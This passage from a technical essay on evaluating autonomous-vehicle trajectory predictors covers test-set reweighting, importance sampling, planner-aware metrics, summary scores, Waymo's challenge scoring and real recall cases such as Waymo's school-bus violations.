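variance = w₁²s₁²/n₁ + w₂²s₂²/n₂ + …

For each type, w is the road share, e is the average error, s is the standard deviation of the error, and n is the number of test cases. The square root of the variance is the standard error of the estimate. The formula treats the cases as independent and the road shares as exact.

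Predictors A and B had errors of 0.50 and 0.45 metres on common cases, and 2.0 and 4.0 metres on swerving cyclists. If these cyclists make up 20% of an enriched test set, the plain averages are 0.80 metres for A and 1.16 for B. Reweighting the cyclists to their 1% share on the road gives 0.515 and 0.486, so B has the lower error again. The reweighted average estimates the road error correctly, but it hides B's weakness on cyclists as much as an ordinary test set would. The main benefit of enrichment is a more precise estimate of the error on cyclists, which a report has to show separately.

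Reweighting has three other limits. Road shares have to come from unfiltered recordings, which contain few rare cases, so the shares are uncertain. Reweighting also corrects only the balance between types, not the selection within them. If a search finds swerving cyclists by looking for violent swerves, the test set will have no gentle ones, and the measured error for swerving cyclists will probably be too high even if their road share is correct. Finally, reweighting cannot make up for cases that had no chance of being selected.

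### Dividing a fixed number of cases

In a test set of fixed size, each extra rare case replaces a common one. Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases, and one type of interaction makes up 1% of cases on the road. A random sample would contain about 100 cases of that type. Raising that number to 2,000 divides the type's standard error by √(2,000/100), or about 4.5. The number of common cases falls from 9,900 to 8,000, which multiplies their standard error by √(9,900/8,000), an increase of about 11%.

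The best way to divide a test set among case types depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. The estimate of overall road error has the lowest variance when the number of cases of each type is proportional to w × s, its road share times the standard deviation of its error. This rule is known as Neyman allocation. To give every type the same standard error, the number must be proportional to s² instead. The table assumes a standard deviation of 1 metre for common cases and 4 metres for rare ones.

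| Aim | Rare cases | Standard error, rare | Standard error, common | Standard error, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the road | 100 | 40.0 cm | 1.01 cm | 1.07 cm |
| Best overall estimate | 388 | 20.3 cm | 1.02 cm | 1.03 cm |
| Strong enrichment | 2,000 | 8.9 cm | 1.12 cm | 1.11 cm |
| Equal precision for both types | 9,412 | 4.1 cm | 4.1 cm | 4.1 cm |

The mix that gives the most precise overall estimate has nearly four times as many rare cases as a random sample, but it is only slightly more precise. Using 2,000 rare cases makes the overall estimate about 4% less precise than the random sample's, a small loss for a much better estimate of the rare type. Making the estimates for rare and common cases equally precise leaves only 588 common cases, too few for most purposes.

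### Why developers turn to simulation

Collecting enough of the most serious outcomes through driving alone is impractical. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concluded that developers would need new ways to test self-driving cars. US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

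That is the best case. Kalra and Paddock calculated that, to estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died. At the death rate of human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that this reasoning ignores everything known about a car except its accident-free miles. The writer's group instead calculated how much those miles add to the confidence engineers already had from design and testing. This seems more realistic, but the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on the earlier confidence. Simulation is one of the main possible sources of that earlier confidence.

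### Importance sampling

A simulator that imitates ordinary traffic also produces mostly ordinary traffic. Importance sampling makes the dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then corrects for this in the result. Each simulated run gets a weight, the likelihood ratio:

weight = probability of the run in normal traffic / probability of the run in the simulation

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of the failed runs) / (number of runs)

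Suppose 0.1% of cut-ins leave a gap of under five metres, and a predictor fails on 20% of these but on no others. Its true failure rate across all cut-ins is 0.02%. Estimating that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value would take about 500,000 runs of plain simulation.

If half the simulated cut-ins are now made short, each short one has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 runs there will be about 500 short cut-ins and 100 failures, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.02%, which is the correct rate. The same precision now takes only about 900 runs.

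Nobody knows in advance which situations cause failures, so the sampling method has to learn which ones to simulate. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) studied this in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, using simulated cut-ins and 74,449 real ones. They defined a near-crash as a gap of one centimetre or less while the following car was moving. Plain simulation produced near-crashes in about 0.06% of runs, and two methods that learned where to sample raised this to between 3% and 4%.

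O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested complete driving systems among five other cars on a simulated motorway. They simulated a batch of runs, picked out the most dangerous, shifted the sampling towards similar conditions, and repeated the process. In the learned conditions, other cars boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster. The table gives the number of dangerous runs per million for one driving system, with standard errors. A run counts as dangerous if the time-to-collision falls below the limit.

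| Limit | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Plain, 100,000 runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

With 100,000 runs each, importance sampling was clearly more precise than plain simulation for the two rarest events and no better at the 0.20-second limit. But learning where to sample took another 500,000 runs, which are not counted in the table. Plain simulation with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.6 at the 0.14-second limit, roughly half that of importance sampling. Importance sampling is more useful when learning where to sample takes few runs, when the event is much rarer, or when developers can reuse what the simulator has learned in many later tests.

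Importance sampling can also miss failures in situations it rarely samples. In the cut-in example, suppose the predictor also fails on one in 10,000 of the longer gaps. The true failure rate is then 0.03%, but 95% of tests with 1,000 runs would contain no such failure and would still give an estimate of about 0.02%. If one did occur, its weight of about 2 would add 0.2 percentage points, ten times the rest of the estimate. A similar problem may explain why O'Kelly and colleagues' estimate at 0.19 seconds is about 2.5 standard errors below the result of the long plain simulation, although chance could also explain it.

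### When simulated people behave unrealistically

The weights correct for how often the simulation samples each situation, but not for errors in its model of normal traffic. If real drivers leave a short gap in 0.3% of cut-ins instead of 0.1%, the predictor's true failure rate is 0.06%. The simulation will still give 0.02%, and adding runs will narrow the confidence interval around that figure without correcting it.

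O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their estimated probability is meaningful only if the model of human traffic is accurate. They trained simulated drivers to imitate recordings from one California motorway, which contain no evidence about cyclists at city junctions. They argue that the search can still find dangerous situations when the model is inaccurate. This supports using simulation to find failures, but not to estimate how often they happen.

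The problem affects a trajectory predictor more directly than a complete driving system. In a simulation, the behaviour model generates the "true" path used to calculate displacement error. If simulated cyclists never look over their shoulder before swerving, a predictor that wrongly ignores this cue will not have a higher error as a result.

### Generating extra cases

Newer generators learn from recordings to produce whole traffic scenes. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* uses one in GALTraj, a method for training predictors. The generator is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic movement step by step. On its own, it tends to reproduce common behaviour, so GALTraj starts from a recorded scene that the predictor got wrong.

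The method adds a little noise to the paths of the road users that the predictor misjudged, so that their unusual manoeuvres remain after the model removes the noise. It adds more noise to the paths of road users who interact strongly with them, and generates everyone else's paths from pure noise. Extra rules discourage that last group from leaving the road or colliding. Without these rules, the generated paths often ran off the road or through other vehicles.

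The tests used recorded scenes, which makes the results much more convincing. On Waymo data, GALTraj reduced the QCNet predictor's minADE on the hardest 1% of cases from 4.81 to 3.43 metres, and its overall minFDE from 0.65 to 0.56 metres. Training more often on the difficult recordings reduced the error on the hardest cases only to 4.30 metres and slightly increased the overall error. Generating scenes without treating difficult cases specially reduced the error on the hardest cases to 4.56 metres.

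If a predictor is trained on generated scenes, testing it on more scenes from the same generator is not reliable evidence that it has improved on real ones. Suppose the generator's cyclists always swerve 1.5 seconds before reaching an open door, while real cyclists swerve between 0.5 and 3 seconds before. The predictor could learn the 1.5-second rule and do very well on new generated scenes without getting better at predicting real cyclists.

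Testing a predictor on its training data can overstate its performance, even when the scenes are real. GALTraj reduced minADE for the hardest 1% of cases by 69% on the Waymo recordings used for training, but by only 29% on those kept for evaluation. The paper used the training-data result only to check that the network could represent difficult cases at all.

Testing with a different generator would help, but two generators trained on the same recordings may have the same gaps. The number of generated scenes is also a poor measure of the amount of evidence. A thousand variations on one recorded U-turn may reveal a weakness that the original didn't, but they provide less evidence than a thousand independent U-turns would.

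### Cases that no recording contains

An event can be missing from a large driving archive and still happen often. If a perfect search of the 6.4 million miles in Xu and colleagues' trial found no example of an event, the rule of three implies that it could still happen as often as once every 2.1 million miles. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year when Kalra and Paddock wrote, so at that rate the event would happen about 1.4 million times a year.

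Developers can stage an event that no one has recorded, on a test track or in a simulator, if someone thinks of it. The test can show, for example, that a predictor fails on a child who runs after a ball from behind a reversing lorry. But without recordings, developers have no good way to check whether the staged child moves like a real one, or to weight the failure by how often the event happens on the road. They have to decide whether to fix the failure based on the harm it could do.

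## Whether prediction scores reflect safe driving

The harm a forecast error does depends on how it changes the planner's decision. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and its predictor is wrong by one metre about two people. One is a cyclist riding 15 metres behind the car. The planner would choose the same path and speed with a perfect forecast, so the error has no effect. The other is a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. The predictor forecasts that she will stop half a metre short of the car's path, which gives the planner no reason to slow down, but she ends up half a metre inside it.

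The predictor keeps receiving new measurements, so the outcome also depends on how long the error lasts. Hard braking stops the car in about 7 metres. If the predictor corrects its forecast after one second, the car has 10 metres left and stops in time. If the correction takes 1.5 seconds, the car has 5 metres left and hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h. Displacement error scores all these mistakes the same, including a one-metre error in the other direction that would make the car brake for someone who was never going to step out.

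### Measures that take the planner into account

One remedy is to run the planner twice, once with the predicted paths and once with the true ones, and score the difference between the two plans. The error about the cyclist behind the car would then not affect the score. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe several similar measures. Planning KL Divergence, designed for object detection, scores detections by how much they change the car's plan. CAPO, a measure for training predictors, gives more weight to road users the car reacts to more strongly.

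These measures still rely on recordings, where everyone else is reacting to the human who drove the recording car. If the planner brakes earlier than that driver did, the recorded car behind doesn't slow down. On the road, when a predictor makes the car hesitate, others go first more often, and the predictor then has to forecast situations that the test set may not contain. Tran and colleagues call this difference between recorded and real driving the dynamics gap.

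To test whether prediction scores reflect safe driving, researchers trained predictors on data from SUMMIT, a simulator of dense urban traffic, and then ran eight of them in the simulator with two planners. The simpler planner, RVO, avoids collisions over a short time window. The other, DESPOT, accounts for uncertainty and for other people's reactions. The researchers ran each predictor through 50 scenarios per experiment. They measured driving quality as the average of three scores: how rarely the car came within a metre of anyone, how fast it travelled and how smoothly it drove.

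A good error measure should have a correlation near −1 with driving quality, since lower errors should go with better driving. The changes in correlation that Tran and colleagues report imply roughly these values:

| Planner | ADE on recorded data | ADE during the simulated drives |
|---|---|---|
| RVO | 0 | −0.77 |
| DESPOT | +0.65 | −0.51 |

With DESPOT, the car tended to drive better when its predictor had a larger error on the recorded data. Tran and colleagues don't believe that large errors help, and neither the positive correlation nor the zero correlation was significant. The correlations for the simulated drives are uncertain too. If each of the eight predictors counts as one data point, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.51 runs from about −0.89 to +0.30.

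Tran and colleagues attribute 77% of the mismatch for RVO, and 70% for DESPOT, to the dynamics gap. Such percentages can overlap, because scoring the best of several predicted futures on the recorded data, instead of a single one, also removed 70% of the mismatch for RVO without any simulated driving.

Computing time also affected driving quality. The constant-velocity baseline takes about 1 millisecond per forecast, while HiVT, a neural network, takes about 24 milliseconds. With DESPOT running in real time, driving quality was 0.753 with the baseline and 0.616 with HiVT. When the simulator ran at a thirtieth of normal speed, which left far more time for each decision, the scores were 0.761 with the baseline and 0.753 with HiVT. The delay therefore explains most of the gap, but HiVT gave no driving advantage even without it.

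Measuring ADE during simulated drives requires a simulator with the planner running in it. A team that has one can count near misses directly, so this version of ADE is probably more useful for explaining bad driving than for detecting it. The score also depends on how realistically the simulated people behave.

### A score that combines accuracy and spread

Da and colleagues studied the same question in December 2025 with newer predictors and real scenes. They trained MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer on Waymo data and ran them on 9,059 nuScenes scenarios. One planner drove the car using six predicted trajectories per road user, and they scored each drive for safety, comfort and efficiency. For each predictor, they then calculated how strongly various measures of its forecasts correlated with that score, apparently across scenarios.

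Besides displacement error, they measured the spread of the forecasts. At each time step, they fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the predicted positions and computed its covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the positions scatter in each direction. The spread is √(det Σ), which is proportional to the area of an ellipse around the predictions, averaged over the forecast. Their argument for including it is that a planner at a busy junction needs to know all the plausible movements, while on a quiet motorway it mainly needs an accurate extrapolation. The combined score, called ED-Eva, is

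score = P × spread − (1 − P) × ADE

where P is a neural network's estimate of the probability that the scenario is critical. The table gives the correlations with driving quality. Da and colleagues reversed the sign of the errors, so every measure ought to have a positive correlation.

| Measure | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE, sign reversed | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| FDE, sign reversed | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
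| Spread alone | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
| Combined score | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

For all three predictors, driving tended to be worse in scenarios where displacement error was lower. These correlations compare scenarios, not predictors, so they don't show that a more accurate predictor makes a car drive worse. Slow, crowded traffic could explain them, because when everyone is crawling, displacement errors are small but the car makes little progress and brakes often. The separate parts of the driving score fit this explanation. Lower ADE went with less efficient and less comfortable driving, but ADE had almost no correlation with collisions (0.02 to 0.12), so it was almost useless for identifying the scenarios in which the car would crash.

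The combined score correlates with driving quality in the right direction for all three predictors, but only weakly. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation in driving quality, and a correlation of 0.18 for about 3%. Spread alone is also unreliable, because its correlation with driving quality is fairly strong and positive for AutoBot but equally strong and negative for the other two.

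For MTR and Wayformer, both ingredients of the score have negative correlations, yet the combination has a positive one. Rearranging the formula suggests why:

score = P × (spread + ADE) − ADE

Neither spread nor ADE can be negative, so a higher P always raises the score. The same forecast, with an ADE of 2 metres and a spread of 0.3, scores −1.77 if P is 0.1 and +0.07 if P is 0.9. Some of the correlation may therefore come from how the network classifies the scenario rather than how good the forecast is. Comparing predictors on identical scenarios, with the same P, would avoid this problem, but the published correlations don't test the score in that way.

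The classifier also makes errors. Da and colleagues trained it on scenarios from MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and report a precision of 89%, so about one in nine of the scenarios it flags isn't critical. Precision doesn't measure how many critical scenarios the classifier misses. The score also rewards any spread among the forecasts in a critical scenario, even if they are scattered across places nobody could reach. Da and colleagues suggest limiting the spread to distances that are physically possible.

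### Judging planned paths directly

Sun and colleagues used a method called FluidTest to compare three planners on 151 difficult scenes. The planner with the lowest displacement error also added dangers most often. In FluidTest, human annotators first judge each planned path. AI models then check it against 32 kinds of threat drawn from California's driver handbook, and people review the cases that remain unclear. FluidTest evaluates planners that work directly from camera images, so its results bear only indirectly on trajectory predictors.

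The scenes come from Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset. The table shows the results for all three planners, with collision threats also counted separately:

| Planner | Average displacement error | No added threat | No added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 35% | 83% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 47% | 84% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 49% | 91% |

The 35% figure probably overstates how dangerous Poutine is, because the 32 threats include needless lane changes and needlessly slow driving. Collision threats are a better measure of danger, and they rank the planners in the same order.

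With 151 scenes, the 95% interval is 28% to 43% for Poutine's 35% and 41% to 57% for RAP's 49%. A paired comparison is more informative. In the human labels, Poutine alone added a threat in 34 scenes and RAP alone in 17 (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.025), so RAP is probably safer on scenes like these. It is less clear that Poutine is more accurate, because the 18-centimetre difference is small and Sun and colleagues give no interval for it.

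They built VMA themselves and tested their own reconstruction of Poutine because its developers had released no code. The labels also depend on the annotators' training. Three annotators from the project agreed in 79% of cases, while two from outside it were less consistent.

Within one planner's results, larger displacement errors were associated with more threats, especially when the errors came late in the forecast. The relationship weakened when Sun and colleagues compared different planners. A developer could reasonably use displacement error to find suspicious cases for one system, but it is a poor basis for choosing between systems. Waymo's human ratings of planned paths did no better, since 40% of the paths in the highest-rated group added a threat.

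Sun and colleagues also asked whether different planners struggle with the same scenes. They argue that a good measure should find scenes that are hard for everyone, which would avoid the problem of tail sets that depend on the model. By their figures, the hard cases of Poutine and RAP overlap by 56% when displacement error selects them, 25% when human ratings do and 73% when added threats do. But the sets differ greatly in size, and large sets overlap more by chance:

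| How each planner's hard cases were selected | Cases, RAP and Poutine | Shared | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% by displacement error | 16 and 16 | 9 | 1.7 |
| Worst 10% by human rating | 16 and 16 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Any added threat | 63 and 80 | 46 | 33.4 |

The 73% overlap is 46 of RAP's 63 cases, but the same 46 are only 58% of Poutine's 80. The displacement-error sets share about five times as many scenes as expected by chance, and the threat sets share about 1.4 times as many. These figures don't support the claim that threat labels find a more stable set of hard cases. The better argument for the labels is that they are directly about danger.

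### Recalls over wrong forecasts

A forecast error can get through a complete driving system and contribute to a collision. In March 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi drove into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The rear section of the bus had hidden the front section from the car's sensors. Cruise said its software had kept relying on the predicted movement of the front section while the rear section was slowing down. The company recalled the software on 300 cars. An evaluation that sorted cases by manoeuvre would probably have classed this one as following another vehicle, a type in which most cases are easy.

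In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes. Waymo said its software had predicted the pickup's movement wrongly because the two trucks faced different directions, and it recalled the software in February 2024. The second collision adds little evidence about how often such failures happen, because it involved the same software and the same pickup.

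### Waymo and stopped school buses

A later Waymo recall concerns a whole driving system that failed in one type of scenario. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on while its signals were still active.

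The software had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The rule had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the system sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus and moved it. The filing doesn't state whether the new method was more accurate on average. Even if it was, testing the predictor alone could have missed this failure, because it came from combining the new predictions with an old planning rule.

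Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, but that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that November, after the update. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by January 2026.

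At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation agency, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote worker a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, as did five human drivers while the bus was stopped. A better trajectory predictor would not have corrected the worker's answer.

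On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after the update. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and some violations, such as the first known incident in the recall filing, don't lead to a citation.

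Waymo's cars drove more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. Analysts have pointed to limits in the data, such as its restriction to urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

Both records can be accurate. A car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash figures, and even a collision would hardly change them. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, which implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. If a car had seriously injured a child beside a bus, the total would have risen to 4 and the reduction would have fallen from 95% to 93%. The crash figures are good evidence about Waymo's driving as a whole, but they can't show whether it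 is safe around school buses or rule out problems with other rare types of interaction. In November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and places where people direct traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

### What single incidents can show

One incident proves that a failure is possible, and an investigation may reveal its cause. But calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many encounters went well. If Waymo's cars had met 1,000 stopped buses in Austin, 24 violations would mean a failure rate of 2.4%. If they had met 100,000, the rate would be 0.024%.

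NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025, so the 12 citations in the recall filing work out to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles involved no stopped school bus, so this figure is of little use for judging the risk at one, and a rate per encounter would be better.

Known incidents are also a selected sample. The bus in the January case had cameras that recorded every vehicle passing its stop arm. A cyclist who has to brake for a robotaxi usually has no such recording, and the company may have the only data on the encounter. So if there are more reports about buses than about cyclists, that doesn't mean buses are the bigger problem.

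An incident is still useful as the basis for a test. After the August 2025 release, a test that required the car to wait beside a stopped bus until the bus turned off its signals might have exposed the failure before it happened with a child boarding. The test would have had to run the complete system, including both the new predictor and the old rule.

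## Choosing which numbers to report

Results for each scenario type are more informative than any total, but buyers and benchmark organizers usually want one figure to rank models by. There are several reasonable ways to calculate it, and the choice can change which model ranks higher.

### Five summary scores

For each scenario type, let w be its road share, e the model's mean error, f its failure rate and v the severity of a failure. Five possible summaries are:

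- **Road-share average:** w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …
- **Equal-weight average:** the plain average of e₁, e₂ and so on, with every type counting the same.
- **Worst type:** the largest of e₁, e₂ and so on.
- **Worst 5% of cases:** the mean error over the 5% of cases with the largest errors, whatever their type.
- **Expected harm:** w₁f₁v₁ + w₂f₂v₂ + …

In this invented example, model X's successful forecasts are all off by 0.5 metres and model Y's by 0.4 metres. Failed forecasts are off by 10 metres in merging, where speeds are high, and by 4 metres in the other types. Severity is a guess at how much harm a failed forecast does compared with a failed forecast for a car keeping its lane.

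| Type | Road share | Severity | Failures, X | Failures, Y | Mean error, X | Mean error, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its lane | 90% | 1 | 2% | 2.5% | 0.57 m | 0.49 m |
| Merging | 6% | 5 | 20% | 15% | 2.40 m | 1.84 m |
| Pedestrian stepping into the road | 3% | 50 | 6% | 30% | 0.71 m | 1.48 m |
| Cyclist swerving around a car door | 1% | 50 | 10% | 50% | 0.85 m | 2.20 m |

Suppose the test set has 10,000 independent cases in the same proportions as the road. The worst 5% for model X are then 500 cases: 120 failures in merging, 208 other failures and 172 ordinary forecasts. Their mean error is

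(120 × 10 + 208 × 4 + 172 × 0.5) / 500 = 4.24 m

Model X's expected harm per case is

0.90 × 0.02 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.20 × 5 + 0.03 × 0.06 × 50 + 0.01 × 0.10 × 50 = 0.22

The table gives all five scores, each with its standard error. Lower is better throughout.

| Summary | Model X | Model Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road-share average | 0.69 ± 0.01 m | 0.62 ± 0.01 m | Y |
| Equal-weight average | 1.13 ± 0.05 m | 1.50 ± 0.06 m | X |
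| Worst type | 2.40 ± 0.16 m | 2.20 ± 0.18 m | Y |
| Worst 5% of cases | 4.24 ± 0.21 m | 4.76 ± 0.21 m | X |
| Expected harm | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.77 ± 0.05 | X |

The differences in the worst type and the worst 5% are small enough to be chance. The other three differences are too large for that, but they don't all favor the same model. Model Y has the lower average error, while model X does better when every type counts equally and has lower expected harm.

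### What each score assumes

The road-share average gives a metre of error the same weight everywhere. It is the least noisy of the four error scores, mainly because 9,000 of the 10,000 cases come from one easy type. Model Y wins on it mostly because its ordinary forecasts are 10 centimetres more accurate, which probably makes little difference to a planner.

The equal-weight average treats every type as equally important, so it depends on how the evaluator defined the types. If the evaluator split merging into four subtypes, each with the same errors as merging had, there would be seven types, and the averages would be 1.68 metres for X and 1.65 for Y. The ranking would reverse although neither model had changed. Small types also make this score noisier, because 100 cyclists count as much as 9,000 cars keeping their lanes.

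The worst-type score depends on only one type, which can differ between models. Here it compares X on merging with Y on cyclists. It suits a rule that no type's error may exceed some limit, but it is a poor way to rank models. It also tends to exaggerate the worst error when there are many types with few examples.

A score based on the worst 5% of cases doesn't require scenario labels, so it can be used on unlabelled data. But the worst cases differ from model to model, and common scenario types can far outnumber rare ones among them. Failures on cars keeping their lanes make up 36% of model X's worst cases and failures on swerving cyclists only 2%, so the score would hardly change if X failed on twice as many swerving cyclists.

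Expected harm comes closest to what matters for safety, but it needs road shares and severities, which are hard to find. It also depends on few events, since 28 failures involving pedestrians and cyclists account for almost two-thirds of model X's score. An evaluator can at least check whether errors in these inputs would change the conclusion. A rough estimate of severity is good enough in this example because, with the other severities unchanged, a failure in merging would have to do about 190 times as much harm as one in lane keeping before Y became the better choice.

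Expected harm is probably the best of the five scores for choosing a model to put in a car, provided the evaluator publishes the severities and tries other plausible values. The evaluator should also report the results by type beside it, because readers can use them to calculate every score except the worst 5% with their own weights.

### How Waymo ranks models

Waymo's challenge for interacting pairs uses a version of the equal-weight average. In the 2025 edition, described in Waymo's *Interaction Prediction*, a model submits up to six joint forecasts for each pair, each with a confidence score. A forecast counts as a hit only if both road users are close enough to their true positions.

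The scoring sorts pairs by object type (vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist). A mixed pair takes the type of its rarer member, so a car and a cyclist count as a cyclist pair. Within each type, the scoring sorts pairs by path shape. The eight shapes are standing still, going straight, and drifting, turning or making a U-turn to the left or right.

Each path shape has its own average precision, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The curve comes from ranking all the forecasts by confidence and working down the list. Precision is the share of forecasts so far that are hits, and recall is the share of pairs for which the model has produced a hit so far.

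Average precision penalizes confident wrong forecasts. Suppose a group has two pairs, and the three most confident forecasts, in descending order of confidence, are a hit on the first pair, a miss, and a hit on the second. Precision is 1 when the model has found half the pairs and 2/3 when it has found both, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If the miss had come last, the score would have been 1.

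The challenge uses a variant called Soft mAP, which ignores a second hit on the same pair instead of counting it as an error. Scores are averaged over the path shapes, then over the three object types and forecasts of 3, 5 and 8 seconds. The challenge ranks entries by this average and uses the miss rate as a secondary measure.

Ettinger and colleagues averaged over path shapes because some, such as U-turns, are much rarer than others. The final score also gives equal weight to pairs of vehicles and pairs with a cyclist, although pairs of vehicles are about ten times as common in the interactive validation set. A model therefore can't do well in this challenge by predicting only cars.

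Results in the original paper show that this choice can change a ranking. Ettinger and colleagues tested one network with and without information about traffic signals. These are the mean average precisions for 8-second forecasts, where higher is better:

| | With signals | Without signals |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle pairs | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Pairs with a pedestrian | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Pairs with a cyclist | 0.01 | 0.03 |
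| Equal-weight average | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Average weighted by share of pairs | 0.063 | 0.053 |

The version without signals does better when the types are weighted equally, and the version with signals does better when they are weighted by their share of the validation set. The paper gives no intervals or case counts for these results, and rounding could account for much of the difference, so they are weak evidence about the value of signals. The version with signals also had a miss rate of 100% on pairs with a pedestrian, compared with 66% on vehicle pairs. The results by type show this difference, but neither average does.

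### What Waymo's ranking still hides

Object type and path shape don't describe an interaction. A car merging in front of another and a car crossing another's path can both count as "vehicle, straight". Each pair is assigned the path shape of its first road user, and Waymo calls the order arbitrary. A pair in which a car drives straight and a cyclist turns left can therefore count as either "straight" or "left".

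The path shapes also have equal weight within each object type, however few cases they contain. If all eight shapes contain cases, each contributes 1/24 of the final score. Five cyclist pairs in a U-turn group would then count as much as thousands of vehicle pairs driving straight, and luck with those five could decide which of two close competitors ranks higher.

Average precision uses only the order of the confidence scores. Halving every score would leave the result unchanged, but a planner that treated the scores as probabilities might then drive quite differently. Waymo also calculates how often the most confident joint forecast overlaps another road user, but does not use this rate in its ranking.

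### The case for a single average

People who prefer a single overall average can object that every refinement makes results harder to compare. Eight models and 20 scenario types produce 160 scores, and in most pairs of models, each will win on some types. A developer who must choose between two versions every night needs a rule that picks one, and a benchmark needs a ranking that everyone calculates the same way.

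An average over all cases is also much less noisy than a score for a rare type. In the example, the standard error is 1 centimetre for the road-share average and 18 centimetres for model Y's error on cyclists. A developer who reacted to every change in the cyclist score would often be responding to noise.

Perhaps the best argument for a single average fixed by the benchmark is that nobody can choose which interaction types to report after seeing the results. If two models are equally good on 20 types, each will come out ahead on about ten of them by luck. Someone promoting either model could then report only those ten and describe them as the important ones.

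These are good reasons to publish an overall average, but not to publish only that. Cyclists barely affect the average, so its precision doesn't help in judging a model on cyclists. Averages are comparable across models only when the test set and weights are the same. Whoever sets those weights also decides how much each type counts, as models X and Y show. A developer could pick a flattering summary score as easily as a flattering type.

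Fixing the types before the test and publishing every row, including the bad ones, deals with selective reporting better than hiding the rows. Developers can still use the average for everyday comparisons. For a release, they could require that the average has not worsened and that no critical type exceeds a preset failure limit. If a type has too few cases to check against its limit, they need more cases or another kind of evidence before release.

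### A results table

Some developers already publish a trained model with a model card, a short document that describes the model's intended use and its performance for different groups. The card could include a table of results by scenario type. The two rows below show invented results for model X on an enriched test set of 5,000 independent encounters. The developer decided before the test that a failure rate above 10% would be a serious weakness.

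| Type, defined before the test | Encounters | Test share / road share | Mean error (95% interval) | Failure rate (95% interval) | Constant-velocity failure rate | Failure rate, five training runs | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging: a car enters another's lane less than 3 s ahead of it | 600 | 12% / 6% | 2.40 m (2.10–2.70) | 20% (17–23%) | 35% | 18–22% | Above the limit |
| Cyclist passing an open car door and moving sideways by over 1 m | 100 | 2% / 1% | 0.85 m (0.64–1.06) | 10% (6–17%) | 12% | 6–15% | Too few cases to judge |

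The first column needs a rule precise enough for another team to find the same cases. A vague rule such as "difficult merging" would let the developer drop inconvenient cases later. A full report should also state when the developer finalized the rules and limits, and label any type added after that date as exploratory.

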